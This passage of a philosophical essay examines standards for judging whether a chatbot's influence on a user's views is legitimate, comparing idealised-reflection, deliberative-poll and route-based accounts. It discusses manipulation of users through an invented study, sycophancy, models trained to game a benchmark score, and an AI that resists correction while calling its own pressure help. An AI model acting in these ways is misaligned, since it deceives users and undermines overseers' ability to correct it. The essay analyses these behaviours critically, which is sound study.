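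- They knew more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which he wants box B.
- They thought faster, which also covers thinking better. With another week's thought, someone with an elaborate plan to reach a banana would see and prefer a simple one.
- They were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of what Fred wants.
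- They "had grown up farther together". The AI has to model how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

The AI acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Where they diverge because humanity hasn't yet made a decision, it leaves the options open. People's wishes also govern the method of extrapolation, so the process can end up replacing its own rules.

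Yudkowsky named three quantities to watch because an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The greater the distance, the less the AI should do based on the result, though a warning should still count at distances where a positive instruction no longer would. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

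His rule for ordinary life is much stricter. A person who wants to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. Yudkowsky meant this for humans and thought a superintelligence would need different precautions. But a chatbot discussing the minimum wage is in much the same position as the helper, and a company that claimed to know what the voter would conclude after infinite reflection would deserve the same suspicion.

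| | What the theory adds | What it holds fixed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Relevant facts and logic, vividly and repeatedly | The person's psychology, including desires too deep to shift | No one; a desire survives or it doesn't |
| Railton | Full and vivid information, freedom from error | The actual person's situation | Her informed self, on what she should want |
| Smith | All relevant true beliefs, coherent desires | The circumstances in question | Any fully rational person, since all would agree |
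| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, better thinking, the character people wish for, shared growth | The minds people start with, but not the method | People's extrapolated wishes, where they agree |
| Byrnes | Unlimited time and good circumstances | Left open | The person's idealised copy |

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Brandt hoped that facts could influence a person without anyone's values affecting the process. David Velleman, in his 1988 article *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that information has no neutral presentation. The voter could see the number of low earners in her state as a figure in a table, as a map, or as a film about one home carer's week. All three can be accurate, but they will probably move her by different amounts. Brandt's demand for vividness favours the film, but many different films could be made. Showing her everything doesn't solve the problem, since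 someone still has to choose the order and how long she spends on each.

This bears on Harms's objection to intense stories about pigs. Under Brandt's procedure, Harms ought to get something close to such stories, if they are true, vivid and repeated. Both positions have some merit, since a person may see the facts properly for the first time after watching one film about a farm, but may just be worn down after forty.

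Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach is unworkable. As Shemmer summarises the argument, full information includes knowing what different lives are like from the inside. To compare them, the informed person would have to take up conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. The blogger Gwern's summary, *Against utilitarianism*, covers two ways around this problem. In the serial version, one person lives the lives in turn and remembers them, while in the amnesia version she forgets each life before the next begins.

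There is a problem whether or not the voter's idealised copy remembers her earlier lives. Suppose she is judging a $20 minimum wage, and lives first as a comfortable professional and then as a carer on $12 an hour. If she remembers the first life, she never finds out what it is like to be a carer who has known nothing else. Forgetting it would let her find out, but the carer and the professional may then reach opposite verdicts, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

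*Against utilitarianism* offers a good reply, that the argument assumes an ideal judge who must never be wrong. An approximate judge can have incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself, as real judges do. A reader of the summary added that if some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. Such cases needn't defeat the view, just as borderline cases don't defeat a definition of baldness.

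Sobel's objection is probably weaker against a test of policy opinions than against a theory of the good life. The voter can learn a lot about a carer's budget without having been a carer. The objection is stronger when someone asks a chatbot whether to have children or leave a religious community, because she would partly be choosing who she will become.

Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* and sets out two of her arguments. One, which resembles Sobel's, is that an ideal adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute insensitivity would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows this to be puzzling but not impossible.

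In her other argument, Rosati grants that the adviser could exist but questions why the actual person should listen. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and so wishes she would stop. But the woman herself has little empathy, and may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Shemmer reports that Rosati was unsure how far this objection holds, since an adviser could keep her authority by addressing the concerns that first made the person want a wider view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so if the woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to a kinder self.

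That seems right for people who have the ideal, but Rosati's objection still applies to those who don't. A voter with no wish to become more sympathetic to employers can fairly say that the sympathetic person who opposes the $20 minimum wage isn't her.

Norlin also points out that both of Rosati's arguments depend on "full information" meaning everything there is to know. The arguments are much weaker if it means everything the person is capable of knowing. The ideal self is then still recognisably the voter, after a few years of very good reading. This is the most plausible version of the reflection baseline, but somebody has to decide how long the voter reads and what they read.

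### More than one ideal self

The choice of reading list matters only if different lists would lead to different conclusions. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that they may well do so. He was criticising the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it, which had been roughly his own best guess.

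He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants only paperclips and has this goal written into a slot in its program. An engineer can make Clippy as clever and well informed as she likes while checking that the slot still contains "paperclips". People have no separate slot for their values, which are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought. The idealising procedure is also meant to determine what a person's values are, so a theorist can't require it to improve her thinking while leaving her values alone.

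The theorist cannot check the result of idealisation against an independent truth about what the person should value, since the view denies that there is one. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to an altruist who has just heard about it. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes. Carlsmith asks whether the altruist's idealisation should include reading the novel, and finds no facts that settle the question.

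The order of events may also affect what a person would conclude on reflection. In ordinary life, a man might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. With different company, he would have had different values. Carlsmith suspects that idealised reflection could work the same way, so that a person who eventually reads every book would end up with different values if she read them in another order.

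If reflection could lead the voter to different views, the reflection baseline has a deeper problem than our ignorance of where she would end up. Suppose a perfect simulator ran her reflection a million times, and she ended at 7 in half the runs and at 1 in the other half. We would know every result, but there would still be no single v*, so her unaided view would be undefined.

This probably affects some parts of her opinion more than others. David Enoch, whom a reader of *Against utilitarianism* quotes, illustrated the difference in 2005 with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. The number of jobs a $20 minimum wage would eliminate is likewise independent of what the voter thinks, so better reflection should bring her closer to the answer, and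 different good procedures should tend to agree. There may be no such independent answer to how she should weigh a café closing against a carer being able to pay her rent. Carlsmith adds that if facts alone can't tell people what to value, having all of them won't help.

Adding still more information also makes the judge stranger. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, except to say that it's a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe would rather have puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and Joe can't use the theory to determine whether he is hearing from a wiser self or an alien.

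### What to do with several endpoints

One response is to count only what all reasonable idealisations share. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about much else. The same reasoning can apply to the voter. Suppose every reasonable procedure would take her somewhere between 6 and 8. Whichever procedure is right, a chatbot that moves her from 3 to 6 brings her closer to its endpoint and so counsels her, while one that moves her from 3 to 2 takes her further away and so manipulates her.

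But she might end at 7 if she began with the stories of low-paid workers and at 1 if she began with those of small employers, even if in both cases she eventually heard everything and made no errors. Any move from 3 towards 7 would then also be a move away from 1, and the shared standard couldn't classify it. This will tend to happen on the contested questions where people most want protection from steering. The standard also needs a definition of "reasonable", and a company that likes a particular answer can get it by excluding the procedures that lead to other answers.

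Another response is to let the voter choose the procedure. She might say that she wants to read the best case on each side for a fortnight and then sleep on it. This is practical because it replaces infinite time with something she can do, and she is less likely to complain that the result isn't hers. Carlsmith sees several problems with defining her real values this way. She may be as torn about procedures as she is about the minimum wage. Her choice may depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. She may also choose badly, for instance by picking a procedure that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned much, and this approach gives no grounds for calling that an error.

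Telling her to use the procedure she would choose if she were wiser is circular, because the procedure was meant to supply the account of "wiser". People's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough to justify it either, since someone whom an AI has brainwashed into loving paperclips may well describe the brainwashing as the moment he saw the light. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in 2004, when he allowed that different starting definitions of what people want might each lead to a different stable final definition. He thought that an AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out as best.

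Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, agrees that idealising produces too many ideal selves, and proposes that a person judge those selves' recommendations from the only perspective she actually has. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a similar approach in which the person takes small steps, such as getting some rest or removing an urgent danger, and each improved self approves the next step. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable process to defer to, and it is a sensible way for a person to think. But it has a weakness as a test of AI influence, because a chatbot that can change her opinion of the minimum wage can probably also change her opinion of which step to take next.

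The remaining response is to accept a set of permissible endpoints. If E contains every view that some reasonable procedure would lead her to, the standard becomes:

> An influence is legitimate if and only if Y(1) is in E.

This allows more than one right answer but still sets a standard. In the voter's case, E contains 1 and 7. Suppose two companies each offer an honest chatbot. One begins with the low-paid workers and takes her from 3 to 7. The other begins with the small employers and takes her from 3 to 1. Both endpoints are in E, so both influences are legitimate, even though they move her in opposite directions to views six points apart. If she used the first chatbot in September and the second in October, each company could claim that its chatbot had brought her to a view she might have reached on full reflection.

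That isn't absurd in itself. Two honest friends could do the same to her, and few people would say that either had wronged her. But a company can pick the endpoint it prefers. Suppose a restaurant chain ran a chatbot that began with the employers for every user in the state. Under the set version, the whole campaign would be acceptable as long as each user ended somewhere in their own E. Any objection would have to consider how the chain chose the order and whether users knew, and the set version doesn't take either into account.

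An example from Shemmer suggests a repair. A person's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion, which the information permits but doesn't require. The convert wants her to convert too, but from her current point of view that would be unreasonable, even once she knows what the convert wants. Shemmer's condition is that an ideal self should give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. A chatbot that met the same condition could tell the voter that she might come to hold either 1 or 7 on reflection, and show her why, but it couldn't tell her that she ought to hold one of them. This condition is attractive, but it no longer tests where she ends up.

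### Whether reflection ends in true beliefs

Byrnes listed his own doubts in a footnote and said he hadn't thought about them much. One is that a person might go mad if she had infinite time. A limit on the reflection could address this, but Carlsmith couldn't settle on one. Even if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and another ten checked every step, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies and a billion years.

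Byrnes also wonders whether an AI built on this idea would resist correction, presumably because it would follow the conclusions its users would eventually reach rather than their current instructions. He expects a capable AI with its own aims to describe its actions in flattering terms, as people do when they call their influence over others "inspiration". An AI that wanted the voter to end up at 7 could sincerely describe its pressure on her as help in reaching a view she would have reached anyway.

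His most awkward question is what fraction of people would reach true beliefs even under ideal reflection. Byrnes's version gives people time and good circumstances but not the facts, and they reflect with the standards of evidence they already have. Suppose the brother-in-law has persuaded Bob to treat every official denial as further proof of a cover-up. With unlimited time, Bob might build a more elaborate conspiracy theory. His v* would then be a false belief, and by Byrnes's formulation, an AI that talked him out of it with accurate evidence would be manipulating him, because it would be pushing him away from v*.

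Railton and Smith avoid this result by giving the idealised person true information from the start. An AI company that did the same for Bob would have to decide which of his beliefs were false before it could say what he would conclude on reflection. That is easy for the belief that the moon landing was faked. But the company would have to take a side in an unresolved dispute among economists to decide how a $20 minimum wage would affect jobs in rural Mississippi, and it would then be telling the voter that she would have reached the same view by herself.

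## The view that AI should move people as balanced public deliberation does

Researchers can't give the voter unlimited time to reflect, but they can have several hundred people discuss an issue over a weekend. A company that judges its chatbot by the deliberation baseline only has to find out which way those people's views moved. It can do that without settling the dispute about jobs in rural Mississippi.

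### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s in response to what social scientists call "rational ignorance". One person's opinion hardly ever changes a policy, so few people have much reason to study the trade-offs of a minimum wage, and an ordinary poll mostly collects their impressions of the headlines.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the procedure begins with a poll of a random, representative sample. The organisers send these people balanced briefing materials and invite them to meet for a weekend. Small groups discuss the issues with a trained moderator and draw up questions, which they put to competing experts and political leaders. The organisers then poll the participants again.

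Some of these polls now take place online. In the events that Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied in *Beyond Polarization*, software moderated rooms of 5 to 12 people, limited each turn to 45 seconds and let the group vote to move on. Two of the events also had a control group, whose members answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion. A control group is useful because people often answer the same question differently the second time, even if nobody has tried to inform or persuade them.

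The lab describes one of its national polls, *America in One Room*, as an attempt to learn what Americans "would really think" if they could weigh the options under good conditions. This standard is close to the reflection baseline, but its conditions are modest enough to provide in practice.

### The case for using it to judge AI

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose these polls as a standard for AI influence. They argue mainly that people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on the right direction of change. A socialist and a libertarian will probably never agree on whether a chatbot should move the voter up or down. But both might accept that a random sample, balanced briefings and questions to experts on each side are a fair way to change people's minds. If they do, they can use the poll results as a standard that neither chose because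 of the answer it gives.

Hewitt and colleagues also think the process avoids the usual objections to persuasion. No party controls it, even if one party's supporters change their views more than the other's. Participants learn facts and hear considerations they would otherwise have missed. When they change their minds, they do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse, so the process plausibly respects their autonomy.

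In a companion essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt reject the no-AI baseline on familiar grounds. They claim that an AI's influence on a user's views should resemble the influence "that user would have experienced" in a deliberative poll on the same topic. If Y(d) is the view the voter would hold after such a poll, the chatbot should leave her with a view close to Y(d).

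They ask readers to assume that opinions in these polls change mostly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence on this from 116 small groups that met in 2021. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the discussions. Opinion tended to shift towards whichever side had more support in the group, and this link was stronger where speakers backed up their statements with examples or anecdotes. Whether the statements contained anything new made no detectable difference.

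This only partly supports the assumption. Reasons seem to matter, but a moving anecdote counted as justification whether or not it was typical. Someone who shifts towards the prevailing view in her room may also just be conforming. Goyal and colleagues note that their analysis can't establish what caused the shifts.

### Four polls and 4,088 conversations

Hewitt and colleagues took their standard from four polls with 2,460 participants in the United States:

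| Poll | Year | US participants | Topics used |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | 2019 | 523 | Tax reform; benefit reform |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 | Fossil fuel targets; alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 | Ranked-choice voting; friction in voting |
| Meta Community Forum on Generative AI Chatbots | 2023 | 393 | Six topics on how chatbots should behave |

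Together these provided 65 proposals on 12 topics, from a wealth tax to whether chatbots should be as human-like as possible. More than half concern chatbots, and those come from a poll run in collaboration with Meta, which also makes one of the models in the experiment. A critic who distrusts AI companies may not accept the poll as neutral, though Meta's involvement doesn't make its results wrong.

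Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. They randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each person had a 75% chance of discussing the topic with the model and a 25% chance of discussing travel instead. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

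The researchers wanted to see how the models influence people by default, so they gave the models no position to argue for. They told the models to conceal which model they were, and encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a partner for exploring their own views. On average, the policy conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages. The researchers included the travel group because talking to a chatbot about any subject might change someone's opinion about how chatbots should behave.

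For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how far the average rating moved after the AI conversations and how far it had moved in the original poll. They then asked whether the proposals that gained the most support in one setting also tended to gain the most in the other.

| | US policy proposals | Proposals about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change after discussing the topic | 0.94 points | 1.30 points |
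| Share who said the conversation changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with the polls, people who discussed the topic | positive, p = 0.02 | positive, p = 0.01 |
| Association with the polls, people who discussed travel | none found, p = 0.46 | none found, p = 0.26 |

A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real association, chance would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time. It doesn't measure how strong the association is. Hewitt and colleagues note that the averages in both datasets are noisy, which probably makes the measured association weaker than the true one. The association also held within groups defined by political party and by initial attitude, although for the US policy proposals they could break the results down only by party.

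This is decent evidence that ordinary conversations with these models and deliberative polls tend to move the average American in similar ways. It is weaker than 65 independent comparisons would be, because many of the proposals are closely related. Someone who comes to favor solar power, for example, will probably come to favor wind power too. The contrast with the travel group is also less decisive than it looks, because that group was a third the size of the other, which made its averages noisier and any association harder to detect.

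The figures of 0.94 and 1.30 ignore direction, so a one-point rise and a one-point fall both count as a change of one. They also include people who answered inconsistently, so they aren't estimates of how far the chatbots moved people.

### Whether the models differ

Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences between the six models in how they changed people's opinions. The models differed significantly on one topic, emissions targets, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the twelve tests run. Participants did, however, rate conversations with DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower ratings on most of these qualities. So how much people like talking to a model may be a poor guide to how much it changes their opinions.

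With 72 combinations of model and topic, however, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Samples that small can reveal large differences but will miss many modest ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which had 19,145 participants, did find differences among seven models, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. It measured persuasiveness, so the two results are compatible. Some models may be better advocates than others and still have much the same effect when nobody asks them to advocate anything.

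Kroner Dale and colleagues find it encouraging that the models had similar effects. The similarity makes it less likely that one company's model is moving its users toward peculiar views. But one would also expect similar effects if all the models had the same slant, which people couldn't escape by switching chatbots.

### The gap between the parties

The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' mean ratings by an average of 0.31 points across the proposals (p = 0.02). After the AI conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

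They also measured the standard deviation, which shows how widely ratings spread around their average. After the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the US policy proposals and by 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots, whereas in the polls it had fallen by 0.13. The rise was probably not chance (p < 0.01), but it was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that discussing a policy with a chatbot drives people apart, though it gives better evidence that the chatbots failed to bring the parties together.

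Even the narrowing in the polls may come partly from answering the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues measured the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of answers in the full 2023 Meta forum, which covered four countries. On the median question, it fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who only answered the survey twice. In the 2022 forum, on the metaverse, it fell by 4.0% among those who deliberated and by 6.8% among those who didn't. If opinions don't converge after a conversation, that is therefore weak evidence that the conversation was unlike deliberation. The partisan gap is a separate measure, and these figures don't account for changes in it.

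Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the cause may be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, though the experiment didn't test this. In a deliberative poll, a Republican who calls a wealth tax theft may sit opposite a Democrat who thinks it's overdue. A chatbot may instead tell each of them separately that they have raised an important concern, which would give neither much reason to move towards the other.

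Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that sycophantic models amplify extreme views, and that users may prefer validation to the challenge that deliberation requires. This is a position paper, and there is little direct evidence on political conversations. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users asked the same questions with the system's memory of them switched on and off, just before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small amount. The audit did not measure what users came to believe. The chatbots in DeliberationBench had no memory of earlier conversations with participants, so any flattery would have had to rely on what participants revealed during the conversation.

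There are other plausible explanations. Ten minutes with a chatbot is much shorter than a weekend of deliberation, and a chatbot's description of a home carer's budget may affect people less than hearing from a home carer. A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give one group a chatbot instructed to challenge them and another group a chatbot instructed to agree with them. If sycophancy is the cause, the parties should come closer together in the first group.

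Hewitt and colleagues warn against making too much of the divergence, since the association with the polls held within each party. This is only partly reassuring, because a constant difference between two sets of numbers doesn't affect their correlation. Suppose deliberation moves Republicans by +0.2, +0.6 and +1.0 on three proposals, while a chatbot moves them by −0.5, −0.1 and +0.3. The chatbot has left them 0.7 points lower on each proposal and moved them the opposite way on two, yet the correlation is perfect. Kroner Dale and colleagues report that people did tend to shift in the same direction as in the polls, so the example doesn't describe their data, but the correlation alone wouldn't rule it out.

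### What an average says about one person

DeliberationBench rests on a claim about what a particular user would have thought after a deliberative poll, but the experiment doesn't test that claim for any individual. One group of Americans deliberated between 2019 and 2023, and a different group talked to the chatbots later, so no one's view after talking to a chatbot was compared with that same person's view after deliberating. The two groups may also have differed in what they had read and lived through by the time they took part.

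Suppose that we could send the same four people down both paths, and that they rated the $20 minimum wage like this:

| | Before | After deliberation | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a Democrat | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Sam, a Democrat | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Tom, a Republican | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Vera, a Republican | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap between the parties | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Deliberation and the chatbot each raise the average rating by one point and narrow the partisan gap by one. They also produce the same set of four ratings, so the spread is identical. But the chatbot moves each person in the opposite direction from deliberation. By the standard that Kroner Dale and colleagues set out, the chatbot has failed all four people, and comparing averages, spreads or party gaps could not detect this.

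The example is extreme, but real polls also contain a lot of movement that averages don't show. Goyal and colleagues checked whether people in the 2023 forum kept their places relative to one another by comparing random pairs. In the control group, which only took the surveys, the person who was more favourable in the first survey was still more favourable in the second about 69% of the time on the median question. Among those who deliberated, the figure was about 66%. People's relative positions changed more with deliberation than with the surveys alone on 41 of the 44 questions. Because participants didn't all shift in the same way, the average shift is a poor guide to how deliberation would have changed any one person's view.

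DeliberationBench compares averages, so it could help to detect a chatbot's influence on a whole population. If a chatbot used by millions of people moves them an average of half a point towards one party's position, it could change an election, and it hardly matters which users moved. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether the chatbot wronged a particular voter.

Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural because people are supposed to accept it for the fairness of the process. But they measure the outcome of the AI conversations, so a chatbot that moved people with its invented study would score as well as an honest one that moved them the same way. Kroner Dale and colleagues concede that a model could move users in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models increase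 belief in true information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

### When the poll is the one that's wrong

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose what goes in the briefing materials can't do so from a "view from nowhere", however hard the organisers try to remove bias. They also acknowledge that the value placed on this kind of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may not share that value. All their participants were in the United States, so the results apply only there.

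The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out many questions, including those on immigration, because the relevant information had changed within a few years. They expect some of the 65 proposals to need new polls soon. The minimum wage isn't among the 65, so scoring the voter's chatbot on her question would require a new poll.

An AI may also do better than the poll. Suppose the briefing on the minimum wage leaves out how many people earn less than $20 an hour, and deliberation moves the average participant down. A chatbot that supplies the figure moves people up. The benchmark counts this against the chatbot, even though the missing figure was relevant. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a model shouldn't be penalised in such a case, and recommend investigating each large divergence individually. They would be especially concerned if a divergence benefited the company that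 made the model.

That is sensible advice, but it weakens the main attraction of the approach. To decide that the chatbot did better than the poll, the investigator has to judge which informed people more accurately or fairly. Agreeing that the poll was a fair process can't settle that, since the question is whether the poll went wrong this time. The socialist and the libertarian may then end up arguing about the minimum wage again.

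For similar reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well. They treat a correlation near zero, and especially a negative one, as a cause for concern, but they don't regard a correlation of 1 as ideal. A company that trained its model to maximise the score would teach it to push people in directions known in advance, by whatever methods worked. This would bring back the incentive to steer people that the no-AI baseline was meant to remove.

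They hope instead that developers will report the result when they release a model. That would require a steady supply of new polls, and it would mean assuming that another random sample would not have shifted very differently. Because experiments with thousands of people are expensive, they plan to screen new models on simulated users first. *Can LLMs deliberate?* gives some reason for caution, since its simulated groups grew further apart where human groups converged.

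Any such report would describe conversations arranged by researchers, which people may rarely have otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom received a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. The DeliberationBench chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone, so neither figure applies directly to them. But a model's score could be accurate for an assigned ten-minute conversation about tax reform and still be a poor guide to the model's effect on someone who mostly asks it for recipes.

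## The view that the route to a belief matters more than where it ends

A chatbot can lie and still pass under any of the three baselines, as long as the lie leaves people at the right place on the scale. A *route-based account* avoids this by judging a belief or value by how the person came to hold it. Two cases support it.

In one case, the voter is at 3 on the $20 minimum wage. Her sister, who works for the state labour department, is coming to dinner next week and plans to bring the real figures on low pay, which would move the voter to 7. On Tuesday a chatbot shows the voter its invented study, and she moves to 7 straight away. At dinner the two sisters agree, so the voter never sees the real figures.

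In the other case, a retired surveyor has spent twenty years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. A chatbot takes the surveyor through the proof, he checks every step over a long weekend, and he gives up the search. He would never have found the proof on his own, and he stopped answering letters from mathematicians years ago.

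Most people would say the chatbot wronged the voter but not the surveyor. The convergence standard, applied with a no-AI baseline and a check a week later, gives the opposite answer in both cases.

| | Ends where they would have ended anyway | Ends somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Good route | The chatbot shows the voter the real figures a week before her sister does | The surveyor follows the proof |
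| Bad route | The invented study gets the voter to 7 a week before her sister does | The invented study moves the voter to 7 when she would have stayed at 3 |

The convergence standard passes every case in the left-hand column and fails every case in the right-hand column, while a route-based account passes the top row and fails the bottom row. Both tests pass the real figures that arrive early and fail the lie that permanently changes the voter's view, so those cases can't help anyone choose between them. The other two cases can help because the tests give different verdicts on them. If the lie wrongs the voter even though her sister was coming, convergence isn't sufficient for legitimacy, and if the proof doesn't wrong the surveyor, convergence isn't necessary.

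The lie is a problem on every reading of "unaided", but the proof is less decisive. A defender of the reflection baseline can reply that the surveyor would have found the proof with unlimited time, though he might never have found it. The defender can avoid this doubt by giving the proof to the surveyor's idealised copy, but then the influence is legitimate because the proof is sound, and the idealised copy adds little.

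The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases with a backup cause in a 1969 article on moral responsibility. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to step in if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Jones couldn't have done anything else, but Frankfurt held him responsible because Black played no part in what happened.

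Like Black, the voter's sister would have produced the same result but never had to. If the roles were swapped, the sister would show the voter the real figures on Tuesday, and the chatbot would have its invented study ready in case they didn't convince her. In both versions the voter would have reached 7 even without the first influence. The versions differ in whether a lie or the truth convinced her. Philosophers still argue about what Frankfurt's cases show about responsibility, but the point about beliefs doesn't depend on that argument.

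### Convergence as a warning sign

The defender's best reply is to treat convergence as evidence about the route rather than as the definition of legitimacy. Honest conversations may be more likely than manipulative ones to leave people near the view they would have reached anyway. A large gap between Y(1) and Y(0) would then be a reason to look at what the chatbot did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 conversations are manipulative. Of those, 60 leave the person with a view she wouldn't have reached unaided, and so do 90 of the 900 honest ones. Then 60 of the 150 divergent conversations, or 40%, are manipulative, compared with 10% of all conversations. Among the other 850, where the person reaches the view she would have reached anyway, only 40, or about 5%, are manipulative. An investigator with limited time should therefore start with the divergent ones.

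But the numbers change if the chatbot has a lot of information that its users lack. If people learn something that changes their view in half of the honest conversations, 450 honest conversations diverge along with the 60 manipulative ones. Only 12% of divergent conversations are then manipulative, hardly more than the 10% found by picking at random. So the more people learn from a chatbot, the weaker divergence is as evidence of manipulation.

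The most sensible use of the convergence standard is still to identify cases that need investigation, which is close to what some of its users had in mind. Carroll and colleagues proposed distance from a safe shift as a reason to examine a recommender more closely, and Hewitt and colleagues wanted someone to investigate each large divergence from a deliberative poll. But the investigator needs to know how to recognize a bad route to a belief.

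### What makes a value a person's own

Philosophers have mostly approached this through *autonomy*, a person's ability to govern herself. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the capacities needed to make decisions, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's motives and values are truly her own, and philosophers disagree mostly about what that means.

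In an influential 1971 paper, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from higher-order desires about them, such as wanting not to want one. In his view, an unwilling addict who takes a drug isn't acting of his own free will, because he is moved by a desire he wishes didn't move him. Someone whose desires agree with her higher-order attitudes acts on motives that are her own.

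As Niker, Felsen and colleagues explain in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, how someone came by the higher-order attitude makes no difference to their autonomy on Frankfurt's view. His view is therefore not yet a route-based account. If a gambling app had given the voter both a taste for roulette and the wish to be the sort of person who plays it, she would still be autonomous on this view.

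Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, tried to close this gap by adding *procedural independence*. A person must identify with her motives without influences that undermine her ability to reflect, such as hypnosis or deception. That seems right, but education also changes how people reflect, so a theorist still needs a way to tell influences that damage this ability from ones that improve it.

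Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives the clearest example of why it matters how a person came to hold her values. Ann, a philosophy professor, works very long hours because over many years she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, and her dean wants her to write more articles. He hires brainwashers, who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. In the morning she wants to work as Ann does, and when she reflects on that desire, she approves of it. Mele held that the values are Ann's own but not Beth's, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't in practice shed.

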